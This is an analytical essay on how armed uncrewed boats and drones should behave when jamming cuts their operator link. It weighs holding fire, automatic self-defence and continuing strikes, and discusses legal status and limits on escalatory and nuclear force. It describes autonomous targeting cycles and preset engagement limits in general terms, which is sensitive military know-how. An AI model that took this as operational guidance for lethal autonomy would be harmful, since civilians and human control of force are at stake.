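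The pressure to switch the default off is harder to remedy. Both armies in Ukraine jam radio links along much of the front, and drones that lose contact there often crash or land in enemy territory. Few figures separate these losses from those with other causes, but an army that expects to lose contact on most flights will not want every drone to turn back when that happens. Manufacturers have adapted to jamming. According to DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, the company expects its Evo Tactical drone to lose communication on missions flown with the stealth switch on, and operators can disable the drone's response to a lost link.

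If an operator turns off the Evo's return setting, pauses the drone in mid-flight and then loses the link, the drone stays where it is until the link returns or its battery runs low. According to the manual, many local laws require the return setting, so the same aircraft may need one default at home and another at the front. Users of armed machines would similarly resist a hold-fire rule. The rule is much easier to keep in peacetime and in crises, when jamming is rarer and a wrong shot has worse consequences, than in a war in which the link is down most of the time.

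### Losing the boat

A machine that will not shoot is also easier to steal. The best-documented case is China's seizure of an underwater glider in December 2016. According to Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*, a small boat from a Chinese submarine rescue vessel picked up the glider while an American survey ship, the Bowditch, was trying to recover it and a second one. The presence of a crewed ship close by did not prevent the seizure. The Pentagon's first statement, republished by Small Wars Journal (2016), described the glider as an unclassified system for measuring such things as salinity and water temperature. Four days after the seizure, China handed the glider to an American destroyer near where it had been taken (DoD News' *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016) calls the seizure unlawful and the glider a sovereign immune vessel).

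Iran tried to capture American surface drones twice within a week in 2022. Late on 29 August, American forces saw a support ship of the Revolutionary Guards towing a Saildrone Explorer, an unarmed wind-powered drone, in the Gulf. They sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians cast off the tow about four hours later, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Foils Iranian Attempt to Capture Unmanned Vessel in Arabian Gulf* (2022). On 1 September an Iranian warship lifted two more out of the Red Sea. Two American destroyers and their helicopters responded, and the warship returned the drones the next morning, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022).

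Those two came back without their cameras. Al-Monitor (2022) reported that the Pentagon said they used commercially available technology and held no sensitive information. According to a timeline by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), an American official could not say whether Iran had removed the cameras.

All four craft were unarmed, so the incidents cannot show whether a gun would have deterred anyone. The harm from not fighting back was limited to two cameras, a few days without a glider and some embarrassment, and nobody was hurt. If the glider had been able to shoot, it might have killed Chinese sailors in peacetime to protect an instrument that measures salt water. But the losses were small partly because the navy had put nothing secret aboard. An armed escort carries missiles, encryption keys and perhaps targeting software that a rival would like to study, so the patrol boat's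 capture would be a more serious loss to its owners.

The usual reply is to make the boat worthless to whoever takes it. It can wipe its keys and software and break the firing mechanisms of its weapons without harming anyone. Scuttling it in open water is nearly as safe if nobody is near. But a boat that explodes with a boarding party on deck kills people without a human decision, which the default exists to prevent, and an enemy could provoke the explosion by boarding. The ICRC's wording allows either self-destruction or self-neutralisation, but only neutralisation is consistent with holding fire when people may climb onto the boat. The owners then have to accept that an attacker can take the hull and learn something from its construction.

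### Leaving the shooting to crews

The other reply is that crewed forces should do the protecting. An American crew was within reach in all three seizures, and in the two Iranian ones its arrival got the drones back without a shot being fired. In the escort case, the patrol boat could likewise watch, warn and stand in the way, while the supply ship's crew or an accompanying warship kept the weapons and the decision to use them. The captain, who can see the two craft and judge them, would keep the duty to defend her ship, and her crew would have the boat's position and last pictures to help.

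This works well for recovering property, which can wait 18 hours, as the Red Sea drones did. An attack on a ship may be over in minutes. The captain can rely on the arrangement only if she has guns of her own or a warship close enough to fire in time, and a navy may send an uncrewed escort because it has no warship to spare. Automatic defences can also fail, so the boat's gun might not have protected the ship anyway. Still, if the supply ship is unarmed and no warship is close enough to help, the default leaves its crew with no armed defence once the link fails.

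## The case for letting the machine defend itself

If the supply ship carries no guns and no warship is close, her crew will want the patrol boat to shoot down whatever is flying at them, whether or not its operator can still reach it. Their best argument is that there is very little time to respond. A radar four metres above the water picks up a missile flying five metres above the waves at about 17 kilometres. A missile just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about a minute, and one at three times the speed of sound takes about 17 seconds. A gun with a range of a mile can fire at the slower missile for about five seconds and at the faster one for less than two. An operator who has to study a picture, recall her orders and press a button may not fire in time, even over a perfect link.

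Large numbers cause the same trouble as speed. Ten cheap drones that fly at 50 metres a second and appear on the radar five kilometres out will arrive together in 100 seconds. The operator then has ten seconds to judge each one, not counting the time the gun needs to turn from one to the next.

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) argue in *Out of the Loop* that combat may become too fast for human operators, and that a craft that depends on an operator stops working once an enemy cuts the link. They use this argument to oppose a ban on autonomous weapons of every kind, which takes much more proof than justifying a gun that shoots at missiles. Arkin's reason for patience is that a machine has no life to lose. That reason is weak against a missile, which has no life to lose either, but strong if the object might be an aircraft with people in it.

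### How automatic defences work

Armed forces accepted this argument decades ago. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, tells the history in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). The kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 first pushed the US military to automate parts of its air defence. Since the 1980s it has had Aegis, which links a warship's radar to its missiles, and Patriot, a missile battery on land. Both have an automatic mode for raids that would overwhelm their operators, who can quickly take back control. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radars, is a warship's last defence against incoming missiles. C-RAM protects bases from rockets and mortar shells, and the Israeli system Trophy protects tanks.

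These weapons differ in size and range but go through much the same cycle:

1. **Detect.** A search radar sweeps the area and picks up objects that might be threats.
2. **Track.** A computer joins successive radar returns into a track, from which it calculates the object's speed, height and course.
3. **Classify.** The computer sorts objects by how they move. A ballistic missile falls steeply and very fast, while a sea-skimming missile flies low and level. Trophy's computer also works out whether a grenade or missile is going to hit the vehicle.
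4. **Compare.** The computer checks the track against criteria that people set beforehand. For Phalanx these include speed and altitude. C-RAM's computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and uses them to work out zones in which the weapon may fire.
5. **Fire.** Phalanx fires a stream of bullets, Trophy a burst of small metal balls, and Aegis and Patriot launch missiles. C-RAM's bullets destroy themselves in the air if they miss, which protects people underneath.
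6. **Reassess.** The radar keeps following the target. Phalanx also tracks its own bullets and corrects its aim. If the target is still coming, the cycle repeats.

In this cycle, the computer needs to establish only that an object is on course to hit the ship at 300 metres a second, not who launched it or why. Deciding whether an approaching fishing boat has hostile intent is far harder, and a system's success against missiles is no evidence that it can do this.

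Existing automated defences have a fairly good record. Speakers told the expert meeting behind ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, intercepted almost 90 per cent of its targets, and that C-RAM had caused no reported collateral damage in 11 years. However, the speakers were describing the systems' merits, some harm may have gone unreported, and Iron Dome had at times mistaken friendly aircraft for threats. Still, governments regard these weapons as lawful, and some participants objected to the ICRC's broad definition of autonomous weapons because it included them.

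### Settings as a ceiling

People make the important decisions about these weapons before anything appears on the radar. A commander decides whether to switch the system on, and whether an operator must approve each shot or the computer fires unless somebody stops it. She can also limit its firing sector, the kinds of target it may engage and how long it stays active.

On the patrol boat, she might allow automatic fire for two hours, to seaward only, and only at objects flying faster than 40 metres a second towards the boat or the ship. She might allow the gun but lock the missiles. These settings would exclude the two small craft from the coast, whatever they did, because they don't fly.

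Settings of this kind limit the force the computer can use. It may fire less often than they allow, because no target appears or a target fails one of the tests, but it cannot loosen them. The person who chooses the settings can also foresee the worst outcome they permit, which in this case is roughly a burst of gunfire at a low-flying light aircraft that happened to head for the ship. She can decide beforehand whether to accept that risk or raise the minimum speed and let the slower drones through.

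How useful a ceiling is depends on how low it is. Work describes two American weapons, one with a low ceiling and one with a high ceiling, and Pentagon leaders trusted only the first. CAPTOR was a mine anchored in deep water that listened only for submarines and ignored surface ships. The navy ran very little risk in leaving it unsupervised, because there were no civilians at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. The LOCAAS, a small flying weapon, was to search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because the risk of hitting the wrong thing grew with the area and duration of the search.

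Work also proposes that the Pentagon adopt principles under which a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack meets the standard of human judgement. The weapon may then finish the sequence without further oversight, within bounds that people have authorised. Supervision would be optional, depending on the circumstances. The ICRC disagrees and demands continuing supervision. The existing American directive is closer to Work's position on defence, since it exempts several supervised defensive systems from senior review.

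The weak point in the case for the patrol boat is that nearly all the reassuring experience comes from supervised weapons, which a person nearby can switch off. That person can rarely judge individual shots. When participants at the ICRC's meeting asked whether there was time to intervene, they were told only that C-RAM ran for limited periods. But the person can turn the system off when a friendly helicopter is due, and C-RAM's zones are only as reliable as the flight data they use. Jamming cuts the boat off from both the person and the data. A designer could make the zones expire when the data grow old, or narrow the target criteria to fast, low missiles once the link fails. Either change would reduce protection somewhat but make the weapon much easier to justify.

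### Whose right of self-defence

The law on uncrewed craft is less settled than the engineering. *Unmanned vessels*, an opinion article in Baird Maritime, raises the questions of whether a warship with nobody aboard can claim a right of self-defence, and whether its government can claim one if another state strikes the ship and nobody dies.

Under the American rules, the right of unit self-defence belongs to a commander, and an autonomous boat is not one. This matters less when the boat is escorting a crewed ship. If the supply ship's captain uses the boat's gun to stop a missile aimed at her crew, she is exercising her own right with a weapon on another vessel. A government can defend that position without settling the boat's legal status. The case is harder when a boat is alone at sea and protecting only itself.

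In wartime, a vessel's legal status matters more. The US Navy's 2022 handbook, as described in the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, reserves belligerent rights at sea, including the right to attack the enemy, for warships. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship belongs to a state's armed forces, carries that state's marks, is commanded by a commissioned officer and has a crew under military discipline. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International Law and the Military Use of Unmanned Maritime Systems*, concluded that uncrewed craft cannot currently be warships. Treating remote control as "command" stretches the convention's text, and a craft without a crew fails the crew requirement.

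Other lawyers interpret the definition by its purpose. States wanted to stop privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy trade, so they insisted on crews that answered to the state. An operator ashore can answer to the state just as well. Britain's Ministry of Defence took this view in a 2021 submission to the House of Lords, according to Marine Technology News. Kraska, Pedrozo and colleagues also write in *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* that existing law allows states to commission uncrewed warships with belligerent rights, according to Defense One (2023).

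There is strong resistance to this. Experts revising the San Remo Manual, the older restatement of the law of naval warfare, were divided, and many opposed counting some uncrewed craft as warships. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* points out that without warship status such craft would be barred from conducting attacks. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, from the Beijing think tank SCSPI, accuses Washington of making up law for its own drones.

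Schmitt and Goddard offer a way round the dispute. A warship may use an uncrewed craft as it would a torpedo or missile, in which case the warship exercises the right, provided it controls the craft closely enough. Jamming puts that control in doubt at the moment the craft would need to fire. A defender of automatic fire can reply that nobody steers most torpedoes after launch either, and that preset limits are themselves a form of control. That would be a reasonable reply for a two-hour setting but a poor one for a craft that has been out of contact for a week. The escort case raises another problem, because many supply ships are auxiliaries, not warships, and an auxiliary has no belligerent rights for the craft to exercise on its behalf.

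### When the only loss is property

In peacetime, the boat's most reliable protection is that it belongs to a state. A government vessel on non-commercial service is immune from boarding and seizure by other states. Germany extends this immunity to uncrewed craft controlled from a ship that is itself immune, while the United States claims it for any government craft, whatever launched it. Schmitt and Goddard think the American position holds even if the craft are not ships, because state property in general has immunity. Immunity obliges other states to leave the boat alone, but it does not determine how much force the owner should use when they don't.

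Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, so a hostile act under American rules may fall short of it. Raul Pedrozo, one of the drafters of the Newport Manual, calls the court's decisions on this "dubious" in an article for SPIL Mumbai. In a 2003 case over Iranian oil platforms, the court did not rule out that mining a single military vessel might be enough. It has not decided whether an attack on an uncrewed vessel could qualify.

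Governments have tested the point publicly once. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone was in Iranian airspace, while the United States said it was in international airspace. *Life, Liberty, and Property?* (Stamper, 2021) describes the American response. President Trump reportedly ordered strikes and called them off, and the United States turned to cyber operations instead. A letter to the Security Council that August listed the shootdown among a series of "hostile acts". The United States did not call the loss of the drone an "armed attack" until January 2020, when it was justifying the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

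Stamper, a US Navy lawyer, argues that destroying an uncrewed system can sometimes amount to an armed attack. She would limit the response by the usual tests of who was responsible, whether force is necessary and proportionate, and whether it comes soon enough. She notes that states have agreed no norms on the matter and recommends a non-binding agreement to set them. Baker (2025) adds that gaps in the law on uncrewed craft make it hard to predict how states will respond to low-level incidents. Silence also carries a risk, because in Stamper's view uncrewed craft attract attackers who assume, perhaps wrongly, that nobody will hit back.

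### Firing on signs of intent

The American permission to fire on hostile intent is disputed even for crewed units. A commenter on Opinio Juris' *Guest Post* (2014) on unit self-defence accepted that a unit under armed attack may respond but thought acting on "hostile intent" went too far.

Many lawyers read international law as allowing a state to use force just before an attack if it meets the test from the Caroline affair, a nineteenth-century dispute between Britain and the United States. The need for force must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice treated necessity as objective, so a state that fires because its machine misread a radar signal cannot plead that the mistake was reasonable.

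Leys proposes a rule for machines under attack in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*. Suppose a missile radar locks on to a swarm of drones patrolling a disputed border, and an incoming missile would destroy 5 to 10 per cent of the swarm. Leys would let the drones evade, but they could not fire at the missile or its launch site until the missile had exploded, unless it threatened human life. The swarm can absorb the loss, and the damage gives its owner proof of the attack and a basis for judging how large the response should be. The delay also gives a person time to step in.

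The reasoning is persuasive about attacking the launch site, where people work, but less so about shooting down the missile, which harms nobody if the identification is right. It also depends on having a swarm, because a single patrol boat that takes the first hit may be unable to respond. With the supply ship in the missile's path, though, Leys's exception for human life applies, and the boat could fire immediately.

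Leys separately proposes a rule for lost contact. If a submersible sent to hunt enemy warships hears nothing from its command for a set period, such as 72 hours, it would stop hunting and go on alert, firing only where the Caroline test would permit. Unlike locking the gun, this rule ends the mission but still allows defence.

### The missile, the launcher and the rest of the force

Shooting down the incoming weapon is the most widely supported form of self-defence. The target is equipment, its path is evidence of the threat, and destroying it ends the danger. Even the ICRC might tolerate an unsupervised gun that did only this over an empty sea. Leys would restrict this kind of defence for swarms that protect nobody.

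There is no agreement on whether a machine may fire back at the launcher. Lin (2016), in *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense*, writes that if an anti-aircraft fire-control radar locks on to a piloted aircraft, American rules may let the pilot destroy the radar with a missile. He asks whether the operator of an armed drone could do the same, but says he has no opinion on the right answer. Firing could endanger the radar's crew to protect a drone with nobody aboard. Leys thinks proportionality may require a machine to hold its fire if only the machine is in danger and shooting back would endanger people.

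The balance changes when the launcher threatens a crewed ship and can fire again, because shooting down one missile does not end the attack. A captain could lawfully fire on the craft that launched it, and there is a fair legal argument for letting her boat do the same. But the boat would first have to identify the craft that fired, and the cycle that stops missiles has no step for that.

Letting the boat fire on other members of the attacker's force has the least support. In peacetime, the second small craft must commit a hostile act or show hostile intent of its own before anyone may shoot at it in self-defence. Sailing beside the first is evidence of intent, but hardly proof. Beyond the immediate scene, the scale of the attack limits the response, a principle that the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea*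 (1995) applies to naval warfare. In 2005 the International Court of Justice found that Uganda's seizure of towns and airports hundreds of kilometres inside Congo did not seem proportionate to the cross-border raids Uganda cited. No published argument for automatic defence comes close to letting a boat make that kind of decision, which the president made in 2019. In war, once a command has declared the whole force hostile, the boat may have permission to engage the second craft, but it is then carrying out its mission rather than defending itself.

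## The case for carrying on with the mission

A weapon can also carry on with its mission when an enemy jams it or shoots at it. Most weapons have always worked this way. A gunner, for example, cannot call back a shell. By the 1980s, Tomahawk cruise missiles could navigate by comparing the ground below them with stored pictures, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. People who favour carrying on ask why a drone should have to stop when its link fails, since commanders already launch weapons they cannot recall.

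Supporters mainly argue that a weapon that stops when jammed is easy to beat. CSIS treats the link to the operator as the critical weakness of today's drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts that link, most of these machines "become scrap". A strike by one short-range drone can require the work of three to six people, and the enemy can waste that work with a jamming transmitter.

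The rule is also hard to exploit. An attacker can disarm a boat that locks its gun when the link drops, and may be able to provoke a boat that shoots back, but neither trick works on a boat that carries on with its mission. Its designers also don't have to build it to recognise an attack. Arkin's observation that a robot has no life to lose supports the rule too, because a commander can let an uncrewed boat take hits and press on where a crewed one would have to turn back.

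How much of this is persuasive depends on whether a person had already chosen the target when the link failed.

### Finishing a strike on a marked target

UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* describes a function that Ukrainian crews call "target lock". The operator finds a vehicle through the drone's camera and marks it. Software then tracks the vehicle from frame to frame and corrects the drone's course. If jamming cuts the video or the control channel, the software completes the attack. The link can also fail without jamming. The Hornet, an American-designed drone, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can break the connection.

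In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex, who had hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, said he could not have done it without the guidance software. Russia has the same technology. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone of this kind, in May 2025.

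CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) has the best public figures on hit rates, drawn from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. Autonomous navigation, including the final approach, raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Crews could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These are estimates, manufacturers have an interest in high ones, and a success may only mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The gain also can't be attributed to jamming resistance alone, because the software compensates for unskilled pilots too. But even if the true gain were half as large, few armies would give it up.

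The technology has spread since then. According to Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, short-range drones began using it on a large scale in 2025, and the fixed-wing drones that hit supply convoys did so in 2026. Axe thinks it has largely solved the jamming problem. RSIS (2026) reports that analysts counted 130 medium-range strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. But a pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and did badly against vehicles moving over rough ground.

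Finishing such a strike raises fairly minor moral concerns. CSIS puts the average range of target recognition in combat at about a kilometre, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 36 seconds. The operator has therefore judged a particular vehicle within the last minute, much as a gunner does. However, the software can play a small part in choosing the target. Mex said that his system had a memory of trained images, such as cars and motorcycles, and that if he set a point two or three kilometres from a car during the approach, the system would adjust to the car.

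### Searching for a target by type

A weapon can also carry on when nobody has marked a target. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to the area where the target should be. If contact then fails, the drone searches for and identifies the target on its own.

Searching for a target is a different technical task from tracking one. A tracker has to find the same object again in the next frame. Search software has to decide whether an object no person has looked at belongs to a category, such as "military truck", that it learned from thousands of images. A tracker typically fails by losing its target, so the drone misses, whereas search software can misidentify an object and cause the drone to hit the wrong thing accurately. The American distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons follows this difference.

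Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, falls between the two. Ukraine said that when some of the drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along planned routes, and their warheads activated automatically on detecting targets. No operator had marked each aircraft, but people had chosen the bases, where a parked bomber is hard to confuse with anything civilian.

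Russia has gone further and removed the link from some drones. Ukrainian analysts who examined wrecks of its V2U drone found that variants recovered in late 2025 no longer had equipment for contacting an operator, according to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026). A version of the small Molniya drone flies between preset points, then searches for, identifies and attacks targets. It has no radio link to jam and no signal to detect, according to Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*. It also has no pilot for the enemy to attack, and drone pilots have become prime targets for both armies.

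On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), operators had programmed it to fly to the station, where its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall instead. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists evidence that nobody was steering it. The drone had a camera but no antenna, and none of the half-dozen drones in its group was transmitting. Salon calls this less complete autonomy than the V2U's because people chose the station.

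The deaths are poor evidence that software makes mistakes pilots would avoid. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming at pumps and propane tanks in these tests. A person sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, and a pilot with the same orders might have killed the same people.

Such weapons are still a small part of the war. In June 2026 Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, wrote that AI that picks its own targets was in early combat testing on both sides, according to tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*. Ukraine has said that a human must make any decision to strike, but Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, acknowledged tests of self-targeting systems in Crimea. Neither government has published a rule for what its drones do when they lose contact.

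### The argument from speed

The US military gave a further reason when it revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. It expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and shooting at it, according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In a new chapter on the future, it reasons that US forces may need completely autonomous systems to keep up, since opponents are making the same advances.

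They hedge this a good deal, warning against depending too heavily on AI output without human oversight. They write that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, which they do not supply. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes, whatever tools they use.

Pentagon officials stress the human role in targeting. One told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said a new network of AI agents would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. These statements need not contradict the chapter, which concerns future systems, because the officials were describing current ones. The first official's claim is still hard to reconcile with Aegis and Patriot, which can fire automatically,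 unless the department does not count their software as AI. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, was more open about where the military may be heading. AP reports that he can imagine AI determining what to hit, provided people are confident it will deliver violence "only where we intend it".

Speed is a weaker reason than jamming for letting a cut-off weapon finish its mission. It is a very good reason to automate a gun that has five seconds to stop a missile, but a boat on its way to attack a harbour may have hours. The drafters are concerned with the pace of a whole campaign, in which the side that takes longer to approve each strike loses targets that move. That would be true even if every link worked perfectly, so an army that accepted the argument would have grounds for removing the operator altogether, not only when the link fails.

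Rivals also create pressure to carry on. CSIS argues that Russia learns from every engagement and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", although it recommends that the United States experiment in its own training exercises. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

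### What can change after contact ends

Suppose the navy sends the patrol boat to sink missile craft off an enemy harbour, and jamming cuts its link an hour before it arrives. Several things could happen in that hour that would make the attack wrong.

The crew of a missile craft may surrender. The law forbids attacking people who have clearly done so, and an operator who saw raised hands could break off the attack. Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel quoted in *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, points out that a pilot, unlike an algorithm, can hesitate or change his mind at the last moment. Designers could train software to recognise a white flag, but an enemy would then have a reason to fly one falsely. For a marked strike, the problem lasts under a minute and is no worse than with a shell. But a boat that searches for an hour may meet people who surrendered long before it arrived.

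Civilians may also arrive, say on a ferry that passes between the missile craft. Supporters' best reply is that a weapon with a camera can check what it is about to hit. An ordinary shell can't, and Kramer reports that some experts therefore think armies should be required to put AI in their weapons. Designers could make the boat abort if it detects a ferry. This is a strong argument for the camera and for breaking off by default when in doubt. It is a weaker argument for the search, because a gunner at least knows roughly where the shell will land.

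A ceasefire is harder, because no camera can detect one. If no weapon can run for more than six hours without contact, governments can plan for a truce by stopping launches and setting it at least six hours ahead. This doesn't help leaders who need to stop at once. Trump's reported decision to call off strikes on Iran in 2019 would have come too late for weapons already out of contact.

Finally, the boat may be working from false data. People in Zaporizhzhia now hang plastic sheets over gas tanks so that drones will not recognise their shape. This may save the tanks, but a drone that fails to find one may go on to the next object that resembles its target. CSIS's interviewees say that AI software can detect decoys and camouflage, but only with constant updates from the battlefield. Errors can also come from the weapon's own side. The expert quoted by UNN warned that a fault during a 200-kilometre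 flight could turn a drone into a threat to friendly troops or civilians. Some targeting specialists hope that automated checks against public maps will catch bad data, but somebody has to run them before launch because a jammed weapon cannot receive corrections.

### Limits of time and area

Supporters answer most of these cases with limits on time and area, like those in the American directive. A weapon that finds no target within the time limit disarms itself.

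A simple example with invented figures shows the effect of such limits. Suppose a drone searches an area that contains 40 civilian lorries, and its software mistakes one lorry in 50 for a military truck. If no military trucks are there, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that it attacks a civilian lorry is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. If the commander shrinks the area until it contains ten lorries, the chance falls to about 18 per cent. In any such search, the risk is highest when the real targets have left, and an operator with no link to the drone will not learn that they have.

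Smaller limits also make the weapon less likely to find its target. A commander who is losing most of her drones to jamming will want to widen them, and the American directive would allow this. When the Pentagon rejected the LOCAAS for searching too widely, it was not losing a war and could do without the weapon.

Designers can also set separate rules for moving and shooting. An Estonian company's drone can either return home or fly on through a jammed zone until it regains satellite navigation, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. The patrol boat could likewise sail on and attack only what its operator had marked, or hold fire until she was back in contact. This would work against a jammer along the route but not against one in the harbour, where a defender would probably put it.

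## Whether escalatory and nuclear force are excluded

Whichever default a navy chooses for its patrol boat, it will want to prevent the boat from using some kinds of force at all. Armed forces already restrict people in a similar way. Higher commanders reserve the decision to use certain weapons or to attack certain targets or areas, and a captain has to ask them first.

### Force reserved to higher command

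The list of weapons and tactics that American commanders need prior approval to use is secret, but the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook*, a public guide for military lawyers, describes its structure. The measures reserved to the president, the defense secretary or a regional commander mostly cover weapons and tactics that are forbidden until one of them gives permission. Lower commanders can use the measures left to them only to restrict their own troops further.

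Older orders and press reports give an idea of what such lists contain. Under a 1975 executive order, American troops need the president's advance approval to use tear gas in war, so a fairly mild weapon needs higher approval than most missiles do. The usual explanation is that any use of gas might provoke the use of a deadlier one. Officers planning the 2003 invasion of Iraq reportedly needed the defense secretary's approval for any strike they expected to kill more than about 30 civilians. During the Vietnam War, Washington restricted bombing around Hanoi and Haiphong and along the Chinese border. President Johnson wanted to keep China, which had entered the Korean War in 1950, out of the conflict.

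Leaders reserve such measures because a single use, even if it destroys little, could bring in another country, break a taboo or lose the government support. For the same reasons, the patrol boat's list would include entering another state's waters, firing at anything ashore, and attacking a warship of a country that has stayed out of the fight.

A reservation means that a captain must ask first. She knows she lacks permission, can request it, and understands what it means if nobody replies. She can also break the rule and answer for it afterwards. If she can save her ship only by hitting a launcher on a reserved stretch of coast, she may decide that self-defence allows it, and a court of inquiry can judge whether she was right.

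The boat cannot request permission while its link is down. If its software weighed the reservation against the danger, as the captain does, a large enough threat would always outweigh the reservation, and so would a false reading of one. An enemy able to feed the boat false signals could cause such a reading. The software therefore has to block any force that requires permission while the boat is out of contact.

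The surest way to exclude escalatory force is to leave the weapon ashore. A boat without a land-attack missile cannot hit a distant port, whatever its software does. A lock that opens only with a code from the person authorized to release the weapon is nearly as good, and the United States has fitted such locks to nuclear weapons since the 1960s. A boundary on the boat's electronic chart is much weaker, because the boat has to know its position and an enemy can fake satellite signals. The boat could allow for this by stopping well short of the boundary, or by locking its gun when its compass and satellite receiver give conflicting readings.

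Hard limits will sometimes forbid what a commander would have allowed. If the attackers fire from a reserved beach, the boat will not fire on them, and the supply ship may be hit. A commander can reduce that risk by approving narrow exceptions before launch, but she has to think of them in time. The remaining risk seems acceptable where the alternative is a machine that could bring a new country into the war by itself.

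### Why a patrol boat has no nuclear option

Three separate barriers stand between a battlefield machine and nuclear weapons, the extreme case. The machine does not carry them, only national leaders can release them, and several governments have promised to keep people in control of the decision.

The first barrier is government practice rather than law. No government is known to have put a nuclear warhead on a patrol drone, an escort boat or a ground robot. The US Air Force came close in the 1960s with the BOMARC B, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed interceptor designed to fly towards enemy bombers under the guidance of computers on the ground, although people still had to order the launch. In 2016, the general in charge of American bombers told Congress that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, particularly for nuclear missions.

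American policy could make this practice somewhat harder to maintain. In August the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington research and advocacy group, reported that the Pentagon was planning guidance that would emphasise tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. Nothing in the report suggests putting them on drones, but the guidance might bring nuclear weapons nearer to places where drones fight.

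The second barrier is release authority. In the United States and France only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and in Britain only the prime minister can. A fleet commander therefore cannot include nuclear force in the rules of engagement she gives a boat. This protects very well against a boat's mistake, but does little against a leader's mistake or against false information that reaches the leader.

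The third barrier concerns the decision and not the weapon, because a ballistic missile has no crew and nobody can call it back after launch. Human control of nuclear weapons has therefore always meant control of the order to launch.

### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the main national statements. The table below gives the most important ones, along with a UN resolution and a clause that Liang quotes from the Senate committee's defence bill.

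| Text | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Informing and executing |
| US and China, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | Executing |
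| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | The whole command network |
| US report to the nuclear treaty conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop", "in all cases", both when the president is being informed and when others carry out the president's decisions | Informing and executing |
| Russian report to the same conference (unofficial translation) | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Not specified |
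| Senate committee bill, June 2026 | No AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | The decision |

The US and Chinese statement, from a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, is the narrowest of the international texts because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American wording of 2022 also covers what informs the president and what carries out the order, and Britain and France have made the same commitment jointly with the United States. Britain separately promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which suggests that it expects to use some AI there.

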